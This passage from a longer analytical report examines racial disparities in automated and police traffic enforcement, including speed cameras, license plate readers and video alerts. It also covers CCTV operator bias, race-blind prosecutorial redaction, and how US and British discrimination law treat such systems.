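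The researchers had to estimate race differently for each source. For road users, they used data from Replica, a company that models travel from mobile-phone locations. The data covered 46 million trips in the Chicago area on a typical day in 2020, before the pandemic (Dean, 2024, *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*). They inferred the racial mix on each road from the census areas where the travellers lived. For camera tickets, they used the census tract to which the city mailed the ticket, and for stops they used the race in the officer's report, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*.

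This makes the camera figure less certain than the police figure. If 60% of drivers in a tract were Black, an estimate based on addresses would assign 60% of the tickets mailed there to Black drivers, even if they had received 80%. Officers' reports would show such a difference between neighbours, so part of the gap between 54% and 70% may come from the way the researchers measured race. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Black drivers would then have to speed past the cameras at more than twice the rate of other drivers on the same road, and neither of the studies of driving speed described below suggests a difference that large.

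Officers also make mistakes when they record race. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* examined drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once, and found that officers had recorded the race of 9% of them inconsistently. Three quarters of that 9% were recorded as both Hispanic and white, so these errors make the figure for white drivers less reliable than the figure for Black drivers.

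A more serious limit is that the cameras and the officers mostly enforced different rules. Speeding accounted for only 3% of Chicago's traffic stops in the records used in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022). More than half of the city's stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment, according to *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024). If Black drivers more often had older cars with broken lights, even an officer who ignored race would stop more of them. *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (University of Sydney, 2024) states that the researchers assumed racial differences in camera offences were similar to those in other traffic offences. Without that assumption, the 54% can't be used as a baseline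 for how many Black drivers an unbiased officer would stop.

Levinson, who worked on the Chicago study, also writes that cameras "don't have racial bias". This goes further than the paper, in which Xu and colleagues found that Black drivers received somewhat more than their share of camera tickets too. Nebiyou Tilahun, another member of the team, told UIC Today that the reason was unclear and might be something the researchers had not examined, such as drivers' ages.

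Chicago's cameras also did not replace police stops. The city introduced speed cameras in 2013, yet stops rose from fewer than 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023, according to Levinson's figures. Drivers were therefore exposed to both the cameras and police stops, which were less fair.

### The same cameras, counted by household

ProPublica analysed tickets issued by Chicago's speed and red-light cameras between 2015 and 2019 and found a much less favourable result. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of the city's households but received 38% of the tickets that went to residents. They received about four tickets per household, compared with fewer than two in majority-white ZIP codes. The city had spread the cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, so the number of cameras does not explain the difference.

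Road design explains some of the difference in ticketing. In 2020 a speed camera on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles an hour over the limit. A camera on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, issued five. Both roads have a 30-mile-an-hour limit. West 127th Street has four lanes, runs past a steel plant and has a pavement on only one side. West Montrose Avenue has two lanes, bright crossings and a concrete island that drivers have to steer around. Chicago is allowed to place speed cameras only near parks or schools, and the camera on West 127th Street qualified because of a little-used bicycle trail.

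These two cameras are extreme cases of a wider pattern. ProPublica found that the ten park cameras that issued the most tickets for this level of speeding were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black census tracts. Of the ten that issued the fewest, eight were on two-lane roads, and only two were in majority-Black tracts.

Location also matters for red-light cameras. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a report for the city (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), reports that red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up about 13% of all cameras but issued 31% of red-light tickets. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, 21% of cameras were this close to a freeway. Location can also reduce the number of tickets a group receives. In majority-Latino areas, 71% of speed cameras were in school zones, where they operate for fewer hours than cameras near parks, and drivers there received fewer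 speeding tickets per vehicle.

ProPublica's result and the favourable one from Xu and colleagues can both be true because they use different denominators. A hypothetical city has two cameras, one on a wide road and the other on a narrow one.

| | Wide road | Narrow road | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Black drivers | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Tickets | 100 | 20 | 120 |
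| Tickets to Black drivers | 80 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 84 (70%) |

At each camera, Black drivers receive exactly their share of the tickets. Across the city, they receive 70% of the tickets although they are half of the drivers, because the road that most of them use produces five times as many. If camera $j$ issues $T_j$ tickets and Black drivers make up a share $b_j$ of the traffic there, then, with proportional ticketing at every camera, their share of all tickets is

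$$\frac{\sum_j T_j\,b_j}{\sum_j T_j}$$

Xu and colleagues compared tickets with $b_j$ on each road. The citywide total also depends on $T_j$, which can be far higher on a wide road than on a narrow one. Tilahun worked on both this study and the report for the city.

ProPublica counted households because it had no reliable figure for the number of motorists in each ZIP code. A count by household measures burden well, but it doesn't separate how much people drive, which roads they use and how fast they go. For example, Black residents of Chicago are about as likely as white residents to drive to work but have longer commutes, so they may pass more cameras.

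Comparing tickets with the traffic on each road means taking the placement of cameras as given, as does comparing alerts within each street. But the city chooses where to put the cameras, designs the roads and sets the speed that triggers a ticket. Chicago officials had seen early evidence of the disparity by April 2020, but in March 2021 the city began issuing tickets at 6 miles an hour over the limit.

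The city defends the cameras on safety grounds, with some justification. Sutton and Tilahun estimate that speed cameras reduced fatal and severe-injury crashes near them by 15%, and a 2017 city report found that Black Chicagoans died in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents. Removing cameras from the most dangerous roads could therefore harm the people who now get the most tickets. But Sutton and Tilahun found little relationship between how many tickets a camera issued and how much it improved safety. On a road like West 127th Street, a crossing island might prevent crashes without fining anyone.

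### Where officers look for speeders

Officers decide where to enforce the law as well as whom to stop. To study where officers enforce speed limits, Cai and colleagues needed to know how much speeding occurred, including speeding that no officer saw. They compared location and speed data from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

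The share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was almost unrelated to the racial make-up of the neighbourhood (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet in each city, areas with 10% of the residents had between 56% and 76% of the speeding stops. Because stops are so concentrated, a small change in where officers wait can greatly change who gets stopped.

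The researchers estimated the effect of neighbourhood with an equation of this form:

$$\text{expected stops} = \mu\,e^{\beta r + \gamma d + c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the amount of driving in a police beat, $r$ is the share of residents who are not white, $d$ measures how common speeding is, and $c$ accounts for differences between cities and years. A positive $\beta$ means that beats with a larger share of non-white residents had more stops than expected from how common speeding was there.

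In Mesa, Arizona, $\beta$ was 2.16, so a beat where 75% of residents were not white had almost three times as many speeding stops as one where 25% were not, given equal driving and speeding. In Houston, $\beta$ was −1.18, so the less white beat had about 45% fewer stops. The Houston result disappeared under a different statistical model, but the variation between cities remained. On average across the ten cities, the less white beat had about 20% more stops, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

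This study measured neighbourhoods rather than individual drivers, left out freeways, and may have covered unusually careful drivers. Its results also seem at odds with ProPublica's account of fast roads in Black neighbourhoods. But the researchers averaged driving over whole police beats in ten cities, while a speed camera records one spot, and a beat with an ordinary amount of speeding can still contain one road like West 127th Street.

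Cameras also concentrate enforcement, because each one enforces the speed limit only where it is installed. They make the choice of place easier to inspect, since a city can publish a map of its cameras, and the city can also move them. If a city put its cameras where officers already made most of their stops, enforcement would stay concentrated in the same places, and the only change would be that officers no longer chose which drivers to stop there.

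*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), a study in the journal Science, used phone location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offending did not explain the gap.

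This is better evidence of bias in speeding enforcement than the Chicago stops, because the researchers knew how fast each person was driving before any officer intervened. The effect is much smaller than Chicago's factor of 2.3, which covers stops for many reasons besides speeding. But Lyft drivers have a strong incentive to drive carefully, and the analysis rests on only about 1,400 tickets, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). The researchers also had to predict drivers' race, partly from photographs, using a model trained on drivers who had stated their race when registering to vote. They suggest "appropriately located" speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement.

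### Plate readers in Oak Park

A speed camera's ticket arrives by post, but a plate reader's alert depends on a list that people compile, and it may lead to a police stop. The evidence from speed cameras therefore doesn't settle whether plate readers are fairer than officers.

Oak Park, a village on the edge of Chicago, began using eight Flock plate readers in August 2022. Its police reported the resulting stops to a citizens' oversight committee, which gave the public unusually detailed figures. *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024), a memo for the committee, reports that the readers scanned more than 5 million plates in 21 months and led to 37 stops. The driver was Black in 28 of those stops (76%). An earlier ten-month study by a local campaign group put the share of Black drivers at 84% (Freedom to Thrive Oak Park, *Research and insights*).

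Of the 37 stops, 28 were of Black drivers. The size of this disparity depends heavily on the comparison. The table applies the formula for relative rates to these figures.

| Comparison group | Black share of the group | Black drivers' rate relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Village residents | 19% | About 13 times |
| Estimated drivers in the village | About 43% | About 4 times |
| Drivers in ordinary Oak Park stops, 2022 | 53% | Nearly 3 times |

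Residents are a poor comparison group because many people who drive through Oak Park live elsewhere. The estimate for drivers is better but uncertain. WBEZ (2023) reports that Illinois estimated a slightly higher Black share of drivers in Oak Park than in Evergreen Park, another Chicago suburb, where the estimate was 43% in 2021 and 42% in 2022. The 2020 estimate for Evergreen Park, made before the state changed its method, was only 7%.

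Comparing alert-led stops with ordinary ones can't establish that the plate readers were worse than officers acting alone, because ordinary stops are mostly about driving and equipment, whereas 32 of the 37 alert-led stops concerned cars reported stolen. To find out whether the alerts singled out Black drivers, an investigator would need to know what share of all the listed cars that passed the eight readers had Black drivers. Nobody has published that figure. The sample is also small. If the 37 stops were independent, the long-run share of Black drivers under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 87%.

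In 15 of the 32 stolen-car stops, the police stopped the car by mistake, because the state's database was out of date and the car was still on the list. Barnhart reports that everyone in these cars was Black, except in one case where the police had not recorded the person's race.

Oak Park's police chief, Shatonya Johnson, told the village board in June 2024 that the problem came from cars that nobody had reported as recovered, not from the camera. She also argued that without the readers, officers would have to make more subjective stops, in which they could see the driver's race, age and sex. Her account of where the errors began is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the errors affected drivers equally, and police still stopped drivers because of them, whichever database was at fault.

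Different rates of car theft can't justify the mistaken stops. The driver of a recovered car may well be its owner, the victim of the original theft. The right comparison group is everyone who drove a recovered car past the plate readers. If most of them were Black, equal delays in removing recovered cars from the list would produce the pattern Barnhart describes. If police were slower to update the list for cars from Black neighbourhoods, that would be a further source of unequal treatment. Comparing the date police recovered each car with the date they removed its plate from the list would help distinguish these explanations.

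Mistaken stops seem to have fallen disproportionately on Black drivers. About 14 of the 22 correct stops involved Black drivers, compared with at least 14 of the 15 mistaken ones. If race and error were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time. There were too few stops to show what caused the difference.

Oak Park ended its contract with Flock on 5 August 2025, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2022). It is unclear whether concern about racial bias led to the decision. *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (Johnson, 2025), a memo written less than six weeks earlier, deals mainly with police elsewhere using plate data for immigration enforcement and an abortion-related search.

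### How a wanted-vehicle list carries errors forward

Outdated lists are also a problem in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of alerts from plate readers in police cars. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the reader had matched the plate correctly but found that the car was not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen car, so there was roughly one false lead of this kind for every two recoveries.

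Such errors can last because an entry in California's state database stays there until the agency that made it removes it. Entries by the Los Angeles County sheriff also don't expire automatically, while those that Los Angeles police add to their own list by hand expire after three days. The police department blamed delays by other agencies and vehicle owners, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. A department can therefore maintain its own list carefully and still act on someone else's mistake.

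One outdated entry can produce many false alerts. If police remove a plate $t$ days late and the owner passes $k$ readers a day, the car can set off about $k \times t$ of them. Passing two readers a day for ten days could cause 20. The chance of a false alert, discussed earlier for fight detectors, is close to 100% each time this car passes a reader. The same delay therefore does more harm to people who live among many readers.

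People can also make errors when they add plates to a list by hand. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) includes several Colorado drivers whom police stopped repeatedly after officers had put the wrong plate on a list. The institute, which is suing two cities over plate readers, attributes about a third of the mistakes in its sample to machine error and the rest to people. It collected the cases from news reports and court records, so the sample can't show how often errors happen or whom they affect most. It found only one place, Oak Park, that regularly published reports of such errors.

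### What half of Louisville's citations can show

In Louisville, officers mentioned license plate readers in 177 criminal citations in 2025. Half of these went to Black people, who make up about a quarter of the population. The Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting's *In Louisville, half the people charged last year in license plate reader* presents these figures from public police records. If everyone charged lived in the city, Black residents received such citations at about three times the rate of other residents. The count may be incomplete because officers did not always mention the technology when they had used it.

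Anthony Piagentini, a Republican city council member, said citations should be compared with each group's share of the crime in question, not with its share of the population. This is a fair objection to treating the threefold gap as proof of bias, but police records may not reflect those shares accurately, as the Oakland drug arrests showed. Amber Duke, who heads the civil-liberties group ACLU of Kentucky, replied that she had no reason to believe Black residents were that much more involved in stealing cars.

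About 70% of the citations began with an alert for a possible stolen car. The number of citations a group receives depends on several steps:

$$\text{citations} = \text{passes} \times \frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{passes}} \times \frac{\text{stops}}{\text{alerts}} \times \frac{\text{citations}}{\text{stops}}$$

"Passes" means the number of times members of the group drive past a reader. A threefold gap could arise at any one of these steps or build up across all four. If Black drivers passed readers three times as often and the other fractions were equal, the cause would be camera placement or travel patterns. If their alerts led to stops more often, the cause would be what officers did after an alert.

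Louisville operates nearly 200 license plate readers but keeps their locations secret, saying criminals could otherwise avoid them. Duke thinks it is "probably safe to assume" that they are concentrated where many Black people live. She may be right, but the assumption needs checking, because in Los Angeles 238 of the 298 fixed readers are on the city's west side or in the Devonshire police area. Council districts or homeowners' donations paid for most of those 238, and Flock lent the rest. The police bought the other 60 and spread them over many areas. But about 1,500 Los Angeles police cars also carry readers, which scan plates wherever officers patrol.

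Louisville could keep the locations of its plate readers secret from the public but share them with an independent auditor. The auditor could compare each reader's alerts with the traffic that passed it. If any alerts were mistaken, the auditor could also check how long those plates had stayed on the list after police recovered the cars.

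## What officers do with an alert

An operator usually has to open the clip to judge an alert such as "possible fight, camera 214", and the clip shows the people whose race, gender and age the software left out. The operator can close the alert, keep watching or ask for a patrol car. Officers who arrive can drive on, talk to the people they find, stop and search them, or use force.

Even if a detector has equal error rates for both groups, differences in these decisions can make the results unequal. The invented fight detector wrongly flagged 198 clips. Suppose those clips are split evenly between the two groups, 99 each, and the operator closes slightly fewer of the false alerts about group B.

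| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 99 | 99 |
| Alerts that the operator closes | 90 | 81 |
| Cars sent | 9 | 18 |
| Visits on which officers stop someone | 3 | 9 |

The operator closes 91% of the false alerts about group A and 82% of those about group B, and so sends twice as many cars to group B. The officers stop someone on a third of their visits to group A and half of their visits to group B, so group B has three times as many needless stops.

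Human review can also correct the errors of biased software. If the detector raised more false alerts about one group because it mistook hugs for fights, an operator who recognised every hug would send no cars to either group in response to those alerts.

### Whom camera operators watched

In *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong describe how people chose whom to watch before software sent alerts. Between May 1995 and April 1996, researchers spent 592 hours in three British control rooms, shadowing 25 operators. They recorded 888 occasions when an operator watched someone for more than a minute, or when somebody outside the room, such as a police officer, asked the operators to use a camera. In 711 of these, they could note the main person's apparent age, race and sex.

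The researchers also classified why operators watched each person. Watching a youth crouching beside a car counted as crime-related, even if he was only tying his shoelaces, because the operator had a definite ground for suspicion. If neither a person's behaviour nor a known record explained the operator's interest, the researchers wrote "no obvious reason". This applied to 68% of the Black people watched and 35% of the white people, to 65% of teenagers and 21% of people over 30, and to 47% of men and 16% of women.

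Operators also watched Black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as expected from their share of the local population. That comparison is less reliable, because the people on a busy shopping street may differ from those who live nearby. The figures on reasons avoid this problem because they cover only people whom operators had already chosen to watch. However, the observers had to judge what counted as an obvious reason, and may have missed something the operator noticed.

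Some cases are easy to judge. Two operators saw two young men, one of them Black, look into a bag, exchange a piece of paper and part with a high-five. The operators suspected a drug deal. When the man with the bag went into a shop, where he worked as a sales assistant, they pointed a camera at it in case he came out with stolen goods. At another site, the bias was official policy, because the police officer who set up the scheme told both shifts that Black youths were the priority target.

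Operators could also fail people by doing nothing. One night, an operator and several police staff watched a man hit a woman during an argument in the street. They booed and cheered as the argument went on, but sent nobody. Norris and Armstrong report that less serious assaults between men outside nightclubs led to arrests. A fight detector might have sent the same alert in both situations, but the people who read it would still have decided whether to send help.

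McCahill studied two shopping malls in a northern British city and found that 88% of the people targeted were in their teens or twenties. When guards went to deal with a group of teenagers, they threw someone out about half the time.

These findings partly support the case for alerts. Operators in the 1990s had to choose from dozens of pictures at once, and Actuate argues that its alerts remove the need for that choice. Software that detected only fights would have given operators no reason to follow the sales assistant. But operators would still have decided how long to watch someone, and that also differed by race. Norris (1997), in *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, reports that three in ten observations of Black people lasted nine minutes or more, compared with one in nine observations of white people.

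Alerts might also lead to more police visits. Operators' watching led to a police deployment in only 45 of the 888 cases, about 5%. Norris explains that operators couldn't order the police to intervene and rarely had a concrete reason to give them. An alert gives operators such a reason, even when it is wrong.

Deployments also depended on how closely the control room worked with the police. One site, based in a police station, accounted for 32 of the 45 deployments. Another accounted for three, and its operators hesitated to call the police even when they had clear evidence of an offence. Real-time crime centers probably resemble the first site more than the second, so what their operators think of the people on screen may matter more.

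Black people made up 32% of those watched but 9% of those arrested. One would expect this gap if operators watched Black people on weaker grounds. But the arrests came from 12 incidents, so the 9% may be one or two people. The percentages are also weak evidence about operators today, who work with different tools and perhaps under stricter rules. A modern study could compare how often operators dismiss alerts about similar events involving different groups.

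### A false weapon alert at a school

In October 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and told the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student.

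The software's alert was wrong, but the reviewers had cancelled it before anyone called the police. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended because the software had prompted a rapid human check. That check could not protect the student, because the principal acted without knowing the result. This risk would be lower for anyone on camera if each cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert, and if they had to confirm the alert before calling the police.

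This one case cannot show whether race, gender or age influenced the software or the people involved. An investigator would need the outcomes of many alerts, including those that reviewers cancelled without further trouble.

### Searches for people

Officers can also introduce race before the software sends an alert, as they did in some of the Flock FreeForm searches that 404 Media examined. Police had used the tool to look for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras. Many of the descriptions were of clothes, build or objects, such as "person on skateboard", and some mentioned signs of political affiliation.

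Naming race in a search isn't necessarily discriminatory. If a robbery victim describes a white woman with blonde hair, leaving out "white" could bring more innocent people into the results. It would be different if an officer with no such description searched for people of one race because he expected them to commit crimes. The searches that 404 Media and Jalopnik quote don't show where the descriptions came from or how the software used the racial terms, and Flock denies that anyone can search by race.

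Flock Safety says that racial slurs and people's names return no results, and that searches touching on freedom of speech or religion can trigger a warning and a review by a superior. Its published examples don't include words such as "Black" or "Asian" used to describe someone, so it is unclear whether the safeguards cover them.

A page on Flock Safety's transparency portal lists people, gender and race under "What's Not Detected" and prohibits use "based solely on a protected class". The list describes plate readers, not the video cameras, which an officer can use to search for a man in a cowboy hat. As worded, the prohibition also doesn't cover a search for a Black man in a red jacket, because that search relies on both race and clothing.

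### Searches for plates

Plate readers do not offer this kind of search. Flock Safety says a detective cannot find a person in the data, even one who walked in front of the camera. But officers who run a plate search are asked for a reason or a case number, and some have entered ethnicity in their answers.

EFF analysed these entries for June 2024 to October 2025. More than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches with reasons that included "roma" or a slur for Romani people, often without mentioning a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times while using a feature that identifies vehicles travelling together. EFF found about 400 more searches that used terms for Traveller communities, especially Irish Travellers.

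The police forces that EFF contacted defended themselves in different ways:

- Palos Heights, Illinois, said that its searches, more than two dozen of them, belonged to one investigation into suspected contracting fraud. It accepted that the wording was inappropriate.
- Irvine, California, said that its eight searches concerned organised thefts, and that officers could have entered a case number or another term.
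- Fairfax County, Virginia, defended more than 150 searches. It said detectives had to use the terms already attached to case files, including files from other agencies.

EFF calls the searches racist by definition. The entries are good evidence that officers used ethnicity to describe a type of crime, since the law has no offence of "roma burglary". They are weaker evidence about how officers chose which vehicles to look for. In Lake County, Illinois, for example, three searches with the slur in the reason field were for a dark pick-up truck, a description that might have come from a victim. To measure the effect on Romani drivers, an investigator would need to know whom officers stopped as a result of the searches.

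Flock can therefore be right that its plate readers do not detect ethnicity, even though officers have used them in investigations they described in ethnic terms. These searches are also much larger in scale than an officer's private notebook. Lake County's three searches covered 14,467 plate readers, and EFF found no sign that any agency sharing its data had objected to searches of this kind.

Automatic filters are unlikely to solve the problem. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) describes filters for searches connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, but does not mention race or ethnicity. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that an earlier Flock tool for blocking improper searches accepted "investigation" and "hehehe" as reasons. The company later replaced the text box with a menu, but an officer could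 still choose a false reason from it.

Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about not giving your* (2026) reports that Flock announced changes in August 2026 meant to address documented abuses by some police. Cities can now block outside searches tied to immigration, but the block is not aimed at entries such as "roma burglary". A stricter rule would require a case number for every search, which should make it harder to search without an investigation. But if case numbers replaced written reasons, the logs would no longer contain the words that EFF used to find these searches. An auditor would then have to read the case files to learn why officers were looking for a vehicle.

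### What it takes to hide race

California has tried to hide race from prosecutors when they first decide whether to charge someone. A 2022 law requires them to make this initial decision from a version of the police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. They then review the full file, and must record and explain certain changes to their decision.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a tool they had developed for this purpose. It uses a language model to replace sensitive details with placeholders such as "[Victim 3]". It has to determine whether "Will" is a name or a verb, and whether "black" describes a person or a car. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

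In a test on 1,067 police narratives, 3.3% still contained at least one of the cues listed in the law after redaction, down from 98.2%. The measure is strict because one missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure. A more capable language model looked for missed cues, and the researchers used a sample of human judgements to correct its errors. Testing also improved the tool, whose first version, for example, did not reliably remove police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

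Walia and colleagues then tested whether removing the listed cues hid race. They took 1,445 reports, each about a single arrested person whose race the police had recorded. A language model rated the clues in each report, including clothing, neighbourhood and way of speaking, and a statistical model used those ratings to predict whether the person was white. They measured the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that the model would correctly tell a report about a white person from one about a non-white person in the same county.

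| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 82.1% |
| What remains after removing the cues listed in the law | 70.2% |
| What remains after also removing location, hair and eye colour, as bc2 does | 62.7% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 52.9% |

A prosecutor always knows the basic facts, so the researchers counted only the signal above 52.9%. The extra redaction therefore removes

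$$\frac{70.2 - 62.7}{70.2 - 52.9} \approx 43\%$$

of the racial signal that remains after following the law (43.1% before rounding). By the same calculation, following the law removes about 41% of the signal in the full report, and bc2 removes about two thirds. Roughly a third of the signal is still there.

These figures assume that the redaction works perfectly, and they measure what a model can infer. A prosecutor with years of experience in one county might do better or worse. Some of the remaining clues are also worth keeping. Walia and colleagues give the example of a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, which a prosecutor may need to read as spoken.

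Race-blind charging hides far more than an attribute-free alert does, but it still leaves some information about race. An alert hides race only until the operator opens the clip. A police department could come closer to California's procedure by showing the operator a stick figure first, recording the operator's initial decision and then showing the full video. If operators changed their decisions more often for one group after seeing the video, the department would have reason to investigate. This would not work for every alert, because a stick figure does not show objects such as a knife. It may also still reveal gender. In an emergency, even a short delay could be dangerous.

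Better blinding doesn't necessarily change the outcome. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2021) studied an earlier redaction tool in a large American prosecutor's office. It found little evidence that race had affected charging decisions before the office used the tool, and charging rates did not change much afterwards. This suggests that blinding has little to correct where decisions are already fair. Walia and colleagues have since completed a randomised trial of race-blind charging, which should give better evidence of its effect.

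### When people guess what is missing

Withholding information can also make decisions less fair if people replace it with assumptions about a group. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms, a policy known as "ban the box". Its supporters hoped to help people with records and reduce racial gaps in employment.

Suppose an employer wants to avoid hiring people with criminal records, and believes that 30% of one group's applicants and 10% of another's have one. Applicants without a record can say so if the application form asks. If it doesn't ask, the employer may reject more applicants from the first group, including some who have no record.

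Agan and Starr tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there. Among employers that had previously asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Because the researchers wrote the applications, differences in qualifications cannot explain the increase.

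Evidence on actual employment is less clear. Doleac and Hansen, in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), estimated that these policies reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. After Burton and Wasser corrected errors in how that study recorded some of the laws, the drop remained in one national survey, but a larger survey showed no clear effect.

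The employers lost access to criminal records but could still infer race, for example from names. Prosecutors who use bc2 have much less information about race, but Walia and colleagues warn that these prosecutors may also guess it. In a county where most arrested people belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that everyone in the redacted reports belongs to that group. That could make decisions equally harsh for everybody without making them better.

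An operator who receives an alert is more like the employer, because the operator can see the apparent race of the person on camera but may lack more relevant facts. The operator can't tell from the words "possible weapon" what the software detected or how often such alerts are right. A close-up of the object and that camera's record of false alarms might give the operator less reason to judge by appearance. The department could test this by showing operators the same clips with and without the extra information and comparing how often they would send officers to people of different races, genders and ages.

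## Discrimination law and how to test a system that records no race

Suppose a police force's fight detector raises twice as many false alarms about one racial group as about another, although nobody intended it to. Under the US Constitution, that gap alone is not discrimination. In Britain it may be, and a force that never checked for such a gap may also have breached a separate duty. So a vendor and a critic could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether the software discriminates.

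### What each kind of claim requires

A person claiming disparate treatment, which British law calls direct discrimination, has to show that somebody treated them worse because of race, gender or another protected attribute. Attribute-free output helps the defendant, because an alert that says only "possible fight" contains no racial label to cite as evidence. But if a council switched on a lingering alert outside one community centre because it wanted fewer Somali teenagers there, it would still be treating people differently because of their ethnicity, even if every alert said "person lingering".

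A disparate impact claim challenges a rule that does not mention a protected attribute such as race, so leaving race out of the alerts is no defence. The claimant shows that the rule burdens one group more, and the defendant then has to justify it. In many versions of the test, the claim can succeed even if the defendant does so, provided a less harmful rule would have worked as well.

The lingering alert in the invented square wrongly flagged 14.6% of the innocent people in group B and 4.5% of those in group A. In a disparate impact case, the department would have to defend its ten-minute limit, and a critic might propose a two-hour limit instead. In a disparate treatment case, the critic would have to prove that the department chose that ten-minute limit in order to catch members of group B.

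### Intent in American law

The Supreme Court set the constitutional standard for discrimination in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the police department in Washington, D.C., failed its verbal test about four times as often as white applicants, but nobody accused the department of intending this. The Court held that the unequal failure rate was relevant evidence but did not by itself make the test unconstitutional. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), it added that officials intend a policy's harmful effect only if they chose the policy at least partly because of that effect, not if they merely foresaw it.

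Judges can infer intent from circumstances such as the size of the disparity, the history of a decision and departures from normal procedure. A department that overrode its own crime analysts and put every aggression detector in one immigrant neighbourhood might struggle to explain that decision. A department that bought a standard product and kept the default settings would probably win a lawsuit over it.

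Some American statutes go further than the Constitution. The most important for policing has been Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many police departments. Justice Department regulations under Title VI long prohibited methods with discriminatory effects. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such regulations, which left enforcement to the federal government.

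The federal government gave up that role in 2025. In April, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In May, the Justice Department moved to drop its case against Louisville's police, arguing that the previous administration had wrongly equated statistical disparities with intentional discrimination. In December, the department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations.

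State law can still cover unintended effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 prohibits state and local bodies from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race or gender, and it lets people sue. Someone challenging Chicago's speed cameras under that law would not have to prove that the city meant to burden Black drivers, but the city could respond with its evidence that the cameras reduce serious crashes.

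An American vendor is therefore mostly right that attribute-free software doesn't violate the federal Constitution when a city buys and uses it without any discriminatory purpose. But the city can't learn from this whether its residents face unequal numbers of false alarms.

### Britain's duty to find out

Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, a claimant alleging indirect discrimination has to identify a practice that applies to everyone and show that it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The practice is then unlawful, whether or not the police intended to discriminate, unless they can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

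In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why their group is at a disadvantage. Older and ethnic-minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. On the same reasoning, a resident could challenge a fight detector without working out whether hugs, long robes or poor lighting caused the false alarms.

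The Act's ban on age discrimination in public functions does not cover people under 18, so a 15-year-old could not bring an age claim against the police if an alert for lingering mostly flagged teenagers.

British public bodies also have an equality duty, which requires them to consider how their policies might affect different groups. Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, relied on this duty when he challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The force had used the system about 50 times, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces. A lower court found no breach because, when the force began its trial of the software in 2017, nothing had suggested that it might be indirectly discriminatory.

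Bridges won this point on appeal. According to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the force breached its duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was. In its full judgment, the court noted that the police had never satisfied themselves about this, "either directly or by way of independent verification". The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not release the force from its duty.

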